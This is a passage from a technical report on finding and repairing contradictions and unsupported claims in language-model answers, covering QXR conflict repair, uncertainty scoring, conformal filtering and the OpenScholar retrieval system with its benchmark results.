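The advantage grows with the length of the answer. An answer with 100 claims has 4,950 possible pairs, and each yes-or-no reply can at best halve the number of possibilities. Any method that relies on such replies therefore needs at least 13 questions to be sure of finding one hidden pair, and at least 18 for a hidden group of three. QuickXplain needs more questions than this minimum, but the number grows only with the size of the conflict and the logarithm of the number of claims. Each separate conflict requires a new search, so repairing an answer with many contradictions takes many questions.

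### Deleting as little as possible

When conflicts overlap, deleting one claim can resolve several of them. Suppose the influenza answer had a ninth claim that conflicted with C3. Deleting C3 would resolve both that conflict and the one with C1 and C2, while deleting C1 would leave the conflict between C3 and the ninth claim.

Finding the smallest set of claims whose removal resolves every conflict can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. QXR instead deletes the claim that appears in the most conflicts and repeats this until no conflicts are left. This doesn't always give the smallest set, but He and colleagues cite a proven limit on how much larger the set can be.

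The shortcut helps only if QXR has found several conflicts before it deletes anything. It can find several at once if someone first divides the claims into overlapping groups, for example by source or topic. In the experiments, He and colleagues treated each set of claims as a single group, so QXR found one conflict at a time and had no basis for choosing which claim in it to delete. In the example with the ninth claim, it could delete C1 in the first round and then have to delete a second claim, which deleting C3 first would have avoided.

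A mistake by the judge can do more harm than an unlucky choice. If the judge wrongly finds all eight claims consistent at the start, QXR returns the answer unchanged. This first check is probably the hardest, because it covers the whole answer, and GPT-5 found far more contradictions in excerpts from the cancer papers than in the full papers. Also checking smaller groups of related claims would reduce this risk but require more calls. If the judge instead reports an inconsistency where there is none, QXR deletes a valid claim.

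### How well QXR works

He and colleagues compared QXR with the single prompt on VitaminC and on sets built from FEVER, another fact-checking dataset. In the table, "valid claims kept" is the share of valid claims that survive the repair. F1 also accounts for the share of surviving claims that are valid. Each arrow points from the result with the single prompt to the result with QXR.

| Model | VitaminC, valid claims kept | VitaminC, F1 | FEVER, valid claims kept | FEVER, F1 |
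|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.854 → 0.975 | 0.912 → 0.965 | 0.805 → 0.977 | 0.889 → 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.877 → 0.983 | 0.915 → 0.960 | 0.833 → 0.977 | 0.907 → 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.617 → 0.957 | 0.762 → 0.966 | 0.901 → 0.947 | 0.944 → 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.574 → 0.968 | 0.611 → 0.976 | 0.984 → 0.958 | 0.989 → 0.964 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.730 → 0.990 | 0.837 → 0.981 | 0.821 → 0.980 | 0.897 → 0.983 |
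| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.926 → 0.995 | 0.954 → 0.975 | 0.975 → 0.980 | 0.976 → 0.985 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.603 → 0.978 | 0.739 → 0.972 | 0.780 → 0.990 | 0.865 → 0.976 |

QXR kept about 95% or more of the valid claims in every case. With a single prompt, six of the seven models had a lower F1 on VitaminC than they would have had by removing nothing, though two were only slightly lower. A VitaminC set has 28 claims on average, four of which should be removed, so keeping them all would give a precision of 0.86, perfect recall and an F1 of about 0.92.

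Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain. On VitaminC, the share of valid claims it kept rose from 0.574 to 0.968. On FEVER, that share fell from 0.984 to 0.958, even though QXR used many more calls.

Opus's starting score on VitaminC is oddly low. With one prompt, only 65% of the claims it kept were valid, compared with 86% if it had kept every claim. Some of its replies may have scored zero because they weren't in the required format, a list with the full text of every claim. If so, the gain is weak evidence of how well Opus reasons about contradictions.

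The VitaminC test also omits the kind of conflict that motivates the method, because all of its planted contradictions are pairs, which a good judge could find by comparing two claims at a time. FEVER comes closer, since its sets combine false claims with the evidence against them, which can be several sentences long, but each conflict is still between a claim and its refutation. Neither test shows how often QXR would find a conflict like the one between C1, C2 and C3, where the judge has to do a calculation that none of the claims mentions.

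The third test used RAMDocs, a collection of questions with retrieved texts that disagree. Each set had 30 snippets and ten annotated conflicts. QXR kept more of the valid snippets than the single prompt did for all five models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (81%, up from 58%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (95%, up from 82%). But for three of the models, it also kept more contradictory material. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, about one in nine of the snippets QXR kept should have been removed, compared with one in 26 for the single prompt, and F1 fell slightly, from 0.882 to 0.870.

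QXR is therefore most useful when an answer is largely sound and keeping its good claims is important. If a single prompt already works well on similar material, the extra calls are hard to justify.

### Contradictions in research reports

Reports by research agents contain many more claims than the influenza answer. Two benchmarks from 2026 score such reports for contradictions in quite different ways.

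In *TVIR*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected reports on 100 tasks from nine systems. They had GPT-5.2 count the factual and logical contradictions in each report and converted the count into a score out of 100. The scores ranged from 76.2 for their own agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 92.4 for Manus 1.6, a commercial agent.

The agent with the lowest consistency score had the highest score for depth and breadth of analysis. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. The scoring also puts longer reports at a disadvantage, because it depends on the number of contradictions rather than their share of the claims.

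Consistency was also a poor guide to whether a report has evidence behind it. The research agents from xAI (Grok 4.1) and Google (Gemini 3 Pro) came second and third for consistency, with 89.2 and 88.5, but had the two lowest scores for citations that support the text, at 17.7 and 15.0. A high consistency score doesn't mean that a report is nearly free of contradictions either, because GPT-5.2 looked for them by reading whole reports, and models overlook many contradictions when they read that way.

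*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) defines internal consistency as whether definitions, premises and figures stay compatible throughout a report. One of its test cases is a report that first defines open banking narrowly, as access to account data, and later uses the term for lending and insurance. People or language models compare two reports on the same question and decide which is better. The benchmark doesn't count contradictions, so the better report can still contain them.

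Trained annotators agreed less about consistency than about any of the benchmark's other seven qualities. Even with a question written specifically for each pair of reports, their kappa for consistency was 0.42, compared with at least 0.68 for the others. With only a general definition, it was 0.35. Small differences between automatic consistency scores are hard to trust when trained readers disagree this much. Zhao and colleagues also found that padding a report with repetition often led LLM judges to prefer it.

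They describe a real case of joint inconsistency in a report on household incomes in China, which divided the population into nine strata. The report put 10% of households in the third stratum, 45% in the fourth and about 25% in the sixth to ninth together. It put about 80 million households in the fifth, which is 25% of the 320 million total that its other figures imply. These four shares add up to 105%, even without the two richest strata. Any three of them add up to less than 100%, so if the strata don't overlap, the four claims form a minimal conflicting set.

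Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping all the figures and repairing the report by stating whether the strata overlap, giving every share as a percentage of the same total, and checking that the shares add up to 100%. The report had described the fifth stratum as the lower half of 75% of all households, which could include some of the households in the strata below. In that case all four figures might be right, and deleting one could remove correct information.

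### Deleting, correcting or qualifying a claim

QXR doesn't account for which claim is more likely to be true. C4 and C5 are tied, so it uses a fixed rule to choose which one to delete. He et al. suggest giving every claim a weight and choosing the deletion with the lowest total weight, so that claims from weak sources or with low confidence scores are deleted first. Deleting two poorly supported claims could then be better than deleting one well-supported claim.

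Deletion also leaves related errors behind. After QXR deletes C3 and C5, the influenza answer is consistent, but C6 is still overstated, C7 still has a misused citation and C8 still has no source. C4 may also be wrong. If the model used the 1.4 in C3 to calculate when hospital cases would peak, C4 depends on a number that is no longer in the answer. QXR keeps C4 because nothing contradicts it once C5 is deleted. Before deleting a claim, someone repairing the answer should therefore check what the model derived from it.

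Deleting a whole claim can also remove details that aren't in dispute. If QXR deleted C4 instead of C5, the official would lose the October 7 start date, which nothing in the answer contradicts. The revision step used by Mündler and colleagues would remove only the timing of the peak from C4.

When sources disagree, deleting the fewest claims favours the majority. Suppose four small observational studies find that a drug prevents strokes and one large randomised trial finds no effect. The claim based on the trial conflicts with each of the other four. Deleting that one claim makes the answer consistent, while keeping it requires deleting the other four. Yet the trial may be the best evidence of the five, and the four studies may have used the same patients. Weighting the claims and deleting those with the lowest total weight could keep the trial's claim if the weights were well chosen, but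 the answer would then give no sign that other studies had found an effect.

Naming the source of each finding removes the contradiction while still showing that the studies disagree, as in "Four observational studies found fewer strokes, but a large randomised trial found no effect."

In other cases the better repair is to state a missing condition. If the 2.2 in C1 comes from a study of a pandemic strain and the 1.4 in C3 comes from an ordinary season, the answer should say so. The official can then use the 1.4 for the coming season and ignore the 2.2. If C1 and C2 are both about this season's strain and have good sources, the number in C3 is the likely error, and the right repair is to change it to 1.98 and recalculate the timing and size of the hospital peak.

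Adding a condition repairs a contradiction only if there is evidence for the condition. A model asked to reconcile C1, C2 and C3 could write that immune people have 2.3 times as many contacts as everyone else. The arithmetic would work, but without a source the model would have replaced a visible contradiction with an unsupported claim that is harder to notice. This is a real risk because models readily supply missing reasoning. Zhao and colleagues removed steps from the arguments in reports and found that o3, a reasoning model, often failed to prefer the intact version. They suspect o3 filled the gaps itself.

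No realistic length of hospital stay would reconcile C4 and C5. If each date comes from a published forecast, the answer should give both and name the forecasts, so that the hospital can prepare for an early or a late peak. If neither date has a source, deleting both is better. Deleting only one would make the answer consistent but leave the official with an unsupported date.

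## Estimating which claims to trust

Checking every claim in a long answer takes time, and for forecasts such as C4 and C8 in the influenza answer, the evidence may not exist yet. A checker with limited time should start with the claims most likely to be wrong. Confidence scores would help identify them and could also guide QXR's deletions.

The easiest way to score how trustworthy a claim is is to ask the model how sure it is. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, had GPT-4 rate claims from biographies it had written on a scale of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". A true claim got a higher rating than a false one about 70% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUROC of 0.70). Guessing would give 50%. When GPT-4 rated the claims while splitting the text into them, AUROC was only 0.54.

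### Asking the same question several times

A better method is to have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its wording, and see which claims recur. A fact that appeared often in the training data will probably turn up in most of the answers, while an invented detail is likely to change. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, used this idea to score sentences. Later methods score single claims:

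confidence = number of answers that support the claim / number of answers

Suppose the model answers the health official's question five more times. All five answers put immunity at 10%, as C2 does. For the peak in hospital cases, one gives 1,500, as C8 does, three give other numbers and one gives none. C2 scores 5/5 = 1 and C8 scores 1/5 = 0.2, so the official should check C8 first. The method needs no outside evidence, and it works with commercial models because it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

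A low score doesn't always mean that the model is unsure, because the other answers may simply have left the claim out. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues adapted to long answers in 2024, avoids this problem by asking about each claim separately:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. For each claim, have a model write a question that the claim answers.
3. Have the original model answer that question several times.
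4. Group the replies that mean the same thing.
5. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of replies in each group.

For C4, the question could be "How many weeks after the start of the season will hospital cases peak?" Higher entropy across the replies means less confidence. With five replies, the entropy is 0 if all are "seven", 0.50 if four are "seven" and one is "ten", and 1.61 if all five differ.

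### Scoring claims by their place in a graph

Scoring each claim by the fraction of answers that contain it produces many ties. With five answers, every claim that appears in just one gets a score of 0.2. Jiang and colleagues break such ties by also looking at which other claims appear in the same answers.

They have the model write five or ten answers, split five of them into claims, and merge the claims into one list without duplicates. The model then judges, for each claim and each answer, whether the answer supports the claim. The result is a graph in which every answer and every claim is a point, and a line joins each claim to the answers that support it. Counting answers is the same as counting the lines at a claim. Closeness centrality, the measure that worked best, uses the distance from the claim to every other point:

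closeness = (N − 1) / (sum of the distances to all other points)

N is the number of points, and the distance between two points is the smallest number of lines that connects them.

Suppose there are three answers and two claims. All three answers support claim A, but only answer 1 supports claim B. The graph has five points, so N − 1 is 4.

| Claim | To answer 1 | To answer 2 | To answer 3 | To the other claim | Sum | Closeness |
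|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

Claim B is three steps from answer 2 because the path goes through answer 1 and claim A.

Closeness can break a tie between claims that the same number of answers support. Suppose we add claim C, which only answer 3 supports, and claim D, which answers 1 and 2 support. B and C are each supported by one answer, so counting answers can't rank one above the other. B has the higher closeness, 6/15 = 0.40 compared with 6/17 = 0.35 for C, because the answer that supports B also supports D, which appears in a second answer.

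Sometimes the graph falls into separate parts, for example when one answer misreads the question and shares no claims with the others. The formula then needs a correction. If n is the number of points in the claim's own part of the graph, then:

closeness = (n − 1) / (N − 1) × (n − 1) / (sum of the distances within that part)

Suppose the first example gains a fourth answer with a single claim that no other answer supports. That claim connects only to its own answer, one step away, so without the first factor it would get the maximum score of 1. With the factor it scores 1/6 = 0.17, while claim A scores 0.53. The formula printed in the paper multiplies by N/n instead, which would favour isolated claims, but Jiang and colleagues calculated their scores with NetworkX, a software library that uses the formula above.

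They tested the method on claims about 100 people from the FActScore biographies and 100 varied subjects from PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known topics. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the claims true or false using Wikipedia. The table gives AUROC with ten answers per subject.

| Model | Biographies, counting | Biographies, closeness | PopQA, counting | PopQA, closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.852 | 0.898 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
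| GPT-4 | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.771 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.756 | 0.784 |

Closeness with five answers also did better than counting with ten in all six cases. On a third dataset, Natural Questions, the two methods were nearly tied, though the automatic labels there were less reliable.

Jiang and colleagues also used the scores to write new answers. They pooled the claims from all the sampled answers, dropped those with low scores, and had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph from the rest. At a factual precision of 95%, the paragraphs contained 70% more true claims than those from the best competing method. SimulRAG, the forecasting system from the first section, uses centrality to help choose which claims to check with a simulator.

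### Which method to use

A broader comparison from February 2026, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found that the graph is rarely worth the extra work. The comparison covers five models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, and generated ten extra answers per question.

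The recommended method refines counting. A small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another estimates the probability that each extra answer supports the claim, and the claim's score is the average of these probabilities. The method's AUROC was never more than 0.01 below that of the best method. Closeness may have lost its advantage because averages of probabilities seldom tie, which left the graph few ties to break.

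Methods that turn each claim into a question did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.65. One reason is that many questions have several correct answers. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a natural question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. The model could give a different correct reply each time, and the method would count the variation as a sign of error. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with larger units that contain several facts.

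The methods also differ in how many additional model outputs they need. For an original answer of 25 claims and five extra answers, the refined counting method needs about six and the graph method needs 16. Asking one question per claim and having the model answer each question six times requires 176. Using more than five extra answers brought almost no improvement.

Even the best scores are only a rough guide, especially for science. The highest AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 across models for biographies, but from 0.67 to 0.72 for questions on science and geography. On those questions, when a true claim was compared with a false one, the false claim scored higher about three times in ten. The scores are also not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean a claim has an 80% chance of being true.

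Removing low-scoring claims still makes answers more accurate, but it also removes many true claims. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones. Someone repairing an answer who has time to check claims would do better to use the scores to decide which to check first.

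A filtered answer can also mislead readers because they can't see the doubtful claims that were removed. The researchers' software therefore reports the original answer and the score of every claim along with the filtered version.

### What agreement between answers misses

Repeated sampling measures how consistently a model makes a claim, but a model can make the same mistake every time. C6, "Cold, dry air causes every winter epidemic", exaggerates a common explanation, so similar wording could easily appear in all five answers, giving the claim a perfect score. Repeated errors are probably one reason no method in either study came close to an AUROC of 1, though the published results don't separate them from other causes.

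The filter can also remove important qualifications. For example, only one of the five answers may mention that the study cited for C7 measured only children's contacts. The filter would then remove that claim, and the reader would not learn of the limitation.

Agreement between answers also doesn't make any one answer consistent. If C4 and C5 appear in every answer, both score 1 although their dates conflict. Pooling claims can even create a contradiction that none of the answers contains. Suppose the model writes three answers about transmission:

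- Answer 1 contains C1 and C2.
- Answer 2 contains C2 and C3.
- Answer 3 contains C1 and C3.

If three answers each contain a different pair of the same three claims, each claim appears in two of the three answers and scores 0.67. Any two of the claims can be true together, so each answer is consistent, but all three can't be true. A filter that keeps every claim scoring above 0.6 would put all three into the new answer, which would then contradict itself. Anyone who builds an answer from pooled claims should therefore check the result for contradictions.

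### Removing claims to reach a chosen error rate

Confidence scores rank claims but don't set the cutoff below which a claim should be removed. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for choosing that cutoff from labelled examples, and Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to language models in 2024. Their method aims to leave a chosen share of answers, say 90%, with no false claims after filtering. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends the method.

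The method starts with a calibration set, a collection of answers in which people have labelled every claim true or false. With 99 such answers and an error rate of 10%, it works like this:

1. Score every claim, for example by counting how many alternative answers support it.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims. If the highest-scoring false claim has a score of 0.6, the cut-off is 0.6, and the filter keeps only claims that score higher.
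3. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest.
4. Take the cut-off in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of answers and α is the error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest cut-off.
5. In new answers, remove every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest cut-off is 0.7. A new answer also has a cut-off, but it is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer's claims. If the new question comes from the same mix as the calibration questions, this hundredth cut-off is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case a threshold of 0.7 removes every false claim.

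This argument holds however good or bad the scores are. If false claims score as high as true ones, the threshold will be so high that few claims of any kind remain. The argument does require at least nine labelled answers for a 10% error rate and at least 99 for a 1% error rate, because with fewer the position in step 4 would be beyond the end of the list.

The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't give each answer a 90% chance of being free of false claims. The rate may be far lower on hard questions, as long as it is high enough on easier ones to bring the average up to 90%. The guarantee also applies to whole answers, so an answer with one false claim among twenty counts as a failure, just as an answer with ten does.

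The main assumption is that new questions and answers are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that shuffling the new examples in with the old ones would make no statistical difference. The guarantee for a threshold based on biographies therefore doesn't extend to influenza forecasts. A forecast like C8 also couldn't be labeled until the season was over, and the next season might be different.

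In principle, the guarantee also covers contradictions, because claims that are all true can't contradict each other. Whether it does in practice depends on how the claims are labeled. If people check C1, C2 and C3 separately and find a respectable paper supporting each, they will label all three true, and the method will count an answer that contains all of them as free of errors.

### Keeping conclusions together with their premises

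Removing claims one at a time can leave a conclusion in the answer without the premises behind it. Suppose the influenza answer also said that each patient infects 1.98 others, a figure correctly calculated from C1 and C2. If C2 got a low score, the filter could delete it and keep the 1.98, and the official couldn't see where the number came from.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues show this happening in a mathematics problem about points on a straight line. The model calculates the slope in two ways, sets the two expressions equal, solves for an unknown, and later makes an arithmetic mistake. Ordinary conformal filtering removes the mistake but also the second expression for the slope, so the next step sets two expressions equal when the reader has seen only one.

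They therefore aim for *coherent factuality*, which requires that each claim follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. To achieve this, GPT-4o draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. The filter then works on groups of claims:

1. Give each claim a risk score, which is higher when fewer alternative answers support it.
2. Choose a risk limit and keep the claims at or below it.
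3. Remove any remaining claim if one of its premises, or a premise of a premise, is missing.
4. Repeat with each possible limit, which gives a series of larger and larger partial answers.

People judge the partial answers in the calibration set. For each calibration example, the method records the risk at which the first faulty partial answer appears. It then chooses a limit for new answers using the same kind of ranking as before.

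The scores can also use the graph, for example by averaging a claim's own risk with the median risk of all the claims that depend on it. If a premise has a risk of 0.6 but the three claims that rely on it have risks of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, its risk falls to (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. This makes the filter less likely to throw out a whole line of reasoning because of one uncertain premise.

The main test used GPT-4's solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with 50 examples for calibration. When 90% of the filtered solutions were coherent and correct, the method kept close to 80% of the claims. When 85% were, it kept nearly 90% of the claims. Ordinary conformal filtering missed its targets when the reviewers also required the premises of each step to be present.

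A filtered solution can be free of errors and still not answer the question. At the 10% error rate, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer, the same share as with ordinary filtering. A partial solution may be more useful as a starting point for finding the answer. Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked GPT to complete the filtered solutions. With the strictest filter, the error rate fell from 28% to 10%. It was 26% when GPT started from solutions produced by ordinary filtering. The gap was smaller with looser filters, for example 14% compared with 19%.

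The method's usefulness in practice depends on the quality of the graph. GPT-4o's first ten graphs all met the formal requirements, but only four of Llama 3.1 70B's first ten did. GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions that contained many claims. Its graphs for biographies made no sense and sometimes contained cycles, since a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their career. Scientific answers often resemble both solutions and biographies, with some claims that depend on others and some that stand alone. In the influenza answer, C3 should follow from C1 and C2, while C7 doesn't depend on any other claim.

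### An extension to physics

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, July 2026) applies coherent factuality to physics. Its system checks each step while the model is writing. It looks for violations of physical laws, such as energy that comes from nothing, and uses a language model to judge whether the step makes sense. When a step fails, the system keeps the earlier steps and has the model continue differently from there. This could prevent an early error from affecting later steps, which filtering a finished answer cannot do.

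The evidence that the system works is weak. Its main result is 50.1% accuracy on PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, compared with 49.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 45.8% for GPT-4, though the paper elsewhere gives GPT-4's score as 43.5%. The system runs on a different model, Doubao, and the paper doesn't report Doubao's score without the system, so the gain over GPT-4 may come from the model rather than the checks.

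A simpler version without the graph did better than the full system on both accuracy (53.1% vs. 50.1%) and the share of its reasoning judged scientifically valid (92.1% vs. 91.7%). On MATH, the full system scored 48.9% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.2%, although Mo and colleagues write that their system consistently outperforms recent reasoning models.

Several passages also match the paper by Rubin-Toles and colleagues almost word for word. They include the report of a replication with Llama, the cost of calibrating on 50 examples and the failed attempt to draw graphs for biographies. It is unclear which of these experiments Mo and colleagues ran themselves. Checking steps as a model writes them may well be a good idea, but their paper doesn't establish that it improves physics answers or that the statistical guarantee holds for them.

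### When the guarantee fails

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary conformal filtering with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes from material fetched for the question. The tests covered biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions, using mostly small open models. GPT-5-nano split the answers into claims and judged them.

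The first test violated the assumption that new answers resemble the calibration set. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote the new answers, but GPT-4 wrote the 50 calibration examples. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target with this model by removing many more true claims, but they behaved differently with other models. Anyone who switches to a new model should therefore label a new set of its answers before relying on the guarantee.

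In the second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell below the target. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the calibration set brought the results back up, but made the threshold so strict that many more answers ended up empty. In real use, nobody would know how many such claims to add.

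Empty answers inflate the standard measure, because an answer with no claims contains no false ones. Suppose a filter empties 40 of 100 answers, and five of the other 60 contain a false claim. The reported rate is 95%, but only 55 of the 60 non-empty answers, or 92%, are free of false claims. Chen and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of answers that aren't empty, the success rate among those, and whether enough information remains to answer the question. In their tests, strict targets left many answers empty or nearly empty, even when the calibration set matched.

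Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as or better than much larger language models that rated the claims. According to the paper, the small models need less than a hundredth of the computing, though its table implies about a thirtieth compared with gpt-oss-20b, one of the larger models tested. Among the language models, larger ones weren't reliably better than smaller ones, so someone checking claims on a limited budget could spend it on labelling more calibration answers rather than on a larger model.

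All of these tests gave the model a text containing the information it needed. A real search can return the wrong paper or miss the right one. If this happens more often for new questions than it did for the calibration set, the guarantee no longer applies.

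## Writing answers from retrieved papers

A language model can write an answer from memory or from papers that a search program has just fetched. The second approach, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the model use findings it never learned in training and lets readers check the answer against the papers.

OpenScholar is a useful example because its developers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released its code, models and search index. Asai, He and colleagues first described it in a preprint, *OpenScholar* (2024). *Nature* published a later version in February 2026 as *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models*, which Ai2 summarises in *Now in Nature* (2026).

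### From question to cited answer

OpenScholar goes through six steps:

1. Search. The collection holds 45 million open-access papers, cut into blocks of 250 words. A small model turns each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and fetches the 100 closest blocks. The system also searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and academic websites.
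2. Rank. A second model reads each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. Papers with many citations get a bonus, and no paper can supply more than three passages. For questions that need several papers, the ten best passages go to the writer.
3. Draft. A language model writes an answer in which numbered citations point to the passages.
4. Criticise. The same model writes up to three comments on its draft, for example that it covers only one type of experiment.
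5. Search again and revise. If a comment points to missing content, the model writes a new search query and adds what it finds. It then revises the answer, one comment at a time.
6. Attach citations. The model looks for claims that need a source but have none, and adds a citation from the retrieved passages.

The last step is risky because the model looks for a supporting source after it has already written the claim. For C7 in the influenza answer, "Closing schools halves transmission", it could easily cite the study of children's contacts, which is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

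Revision can also make an answer worse. When Asai and colleagues used the system to produce training examples, a model rated the first draft above the final version about 20% of the time, because the final version was over-edited or repetitive. They used the better examples to train their own writing model, OpenScholar-8B, from the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers removed one step at a time to see which mattered, and scored the citations with F1, which combines citation precision and recall. With GPT-4o as the writer, F1 on computer science questions fell from 39.5 to 22.9 without ranking, to 31.0 without self-criticism and to 30.6 without the final citation step. With OpenScholar-8B, ranking mattered just as much, but removing self-criticism raised F1 slightly, from 47.9 to 50.2, perhaps because a small model can't criticize its own answers well enough to benefit.

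Giving the writing model more passages doesn't always help either. Llama 3.1 8B gave its best answers with ten passages and got worse with more, although it can accept much longer inputs. The trained version handled up to 20.

### How ScholarQABench scores an answer

Asai and colleagues also built a test, ScholarQABench, with 2,967 new questions written by experts who had a PhD or were working towards one. Each question requires several papers to answer. The 2,759 questions in biomedicine and neuroscience have no reference answers, so for these the test grades only the citations. For another 108, in computer science, biomedicine and physics, experts wrote answers, which took them an average of 56 minutes each.

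For each of the remaining 100 questions, all in computer science, two experts searched the web and wrote a checklist of what a correct answer must or should include, with 4.4 items on average. A language model grades each answer, basing 60% of the score on the checklist and 40% on general qualities such as length, expertise and citations.

This score, which Asai and colleagues call "correctness", is closer to a measure of coverage. An answer could include every item on the checklist, add three false claims and still score well. The checklists also often include background that isn't strictly necessary, which language models are good at supplying.

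The table gives the results for the computer science questions. In each cell, the first number is the correctness score and the second is the citation F1, both out of 100.

| Writer | From memory | With retrieved passages | Full OpenScholar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.0 / 0.1 | 52.4 / 31.1 | 57.7 / 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.9 / 0.0 | 48.5 / 24.5 | 52.5 / 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 / 0.0 | 46.7 / 26.1 | 51.1 / 47.9 (OpenScholar-8B) |

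Giving the model passages accounts for about half of the gain in correctness. The rest comes from the other steps and, for the 8B model, from training. PaperQA2, a rival system that used GPT-4o, scored 45.6 for correctness and 48.0 for citations.

When the models wrote from memory, most of the papers they cited didn't exist. GPT-4o invented 78.7% of its references in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine. The Llama models did about as badly or worse, while OpenScholar-8B invented none.

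That zero follows from the design, since each citation number points to a passage that the search has found. The passage may still not support the claim, and a citation F1 of 47.9 suggests that it often didn't. The true F1 may be somewhat higher, because the scoring checks each sentence separately and gives a sentence no credit when the citation that covers it appears in the next one.

### Comparison with human experts

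Sixteen experts compared answers from three systems with the 108 human-written ones. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answer in 70% of comparisons, OpenScholar-8B in 51% and GPT-4o without retrieval in 32%.

OpenScholar's answers were also much longer than the experts'. Its two systems averaged 1,447 and 706 words per answer in the published version, compared with 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. Asai and colleagues tested whether length explained the preference by having GPT-4o shorten 50 of the answers it had written for OpenScholar to about 333 words. Experts still preferred these to the expert-written answers or called it a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full answers, so length alone doesn't explain the preference.

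A bigger problem is that the raters judged organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, while citation accuracy was measured separately and automatically. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have paid more attention to the writing than to the facts. Of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. The comparison is good evidence that experts find the answers useful, but it doesn't show whether the answers contain fewer errors than the human-written ones.

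### Results with newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and later systems cite better. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, tested GLM-5, a much larger open model from 2026. GLM-5 reached a citation F1 of 67.0 in biomedicine and 68.5 in neuroscience using OpenScholar's papers, an ordinary keyword search and a single prompt. The best OpenScholar scores were 55.9 and 63.1. GLM-5 reached 73.8 and 79.4 with the laboratory's own search system, in which a model writes several queries and picks out the relevant sentences.

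Better retrieval also helps when an older model writes the answer. In *Large Knowledge Model* (2026), a similar system that used GPT-4o to write answers scored 58.7 for citations on the computer science questions, 19 points more than OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Its score for answer quality was only about one point higher, at 59.0. Better retrieval seems to improve the link between claims and sources much more than it improves the answer's coverage.

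Newer models also invent fewer references, though the evidence comes from a different task. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) had three models produce bibliography entries and scored each field, such as the volume number, separately. GPT-5 had the highest rate of invented fields, at 2.2%. Missing fields were more common, and only about half of each model's entries were entirely correct.

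The computer science part of ScholarQABench has since grown into ScholarQA-CS2, one of the tests for research agents in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025). ScholarQA-CS2 scores how much of a checklist an answer covers, how much of the answer is relevant, and how well the citations support it. Asta Scholar QA, Elicit and SciSpace Deep Review scored about 85% or higher, according to Ai2's *AstaBench* page. Ai2 replaced the scoring model in spring 2026, so scores from before and after may not be comparable (Ai2, *AstaBench update spring 2026*, 2026).

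### How early errors spread in research agents

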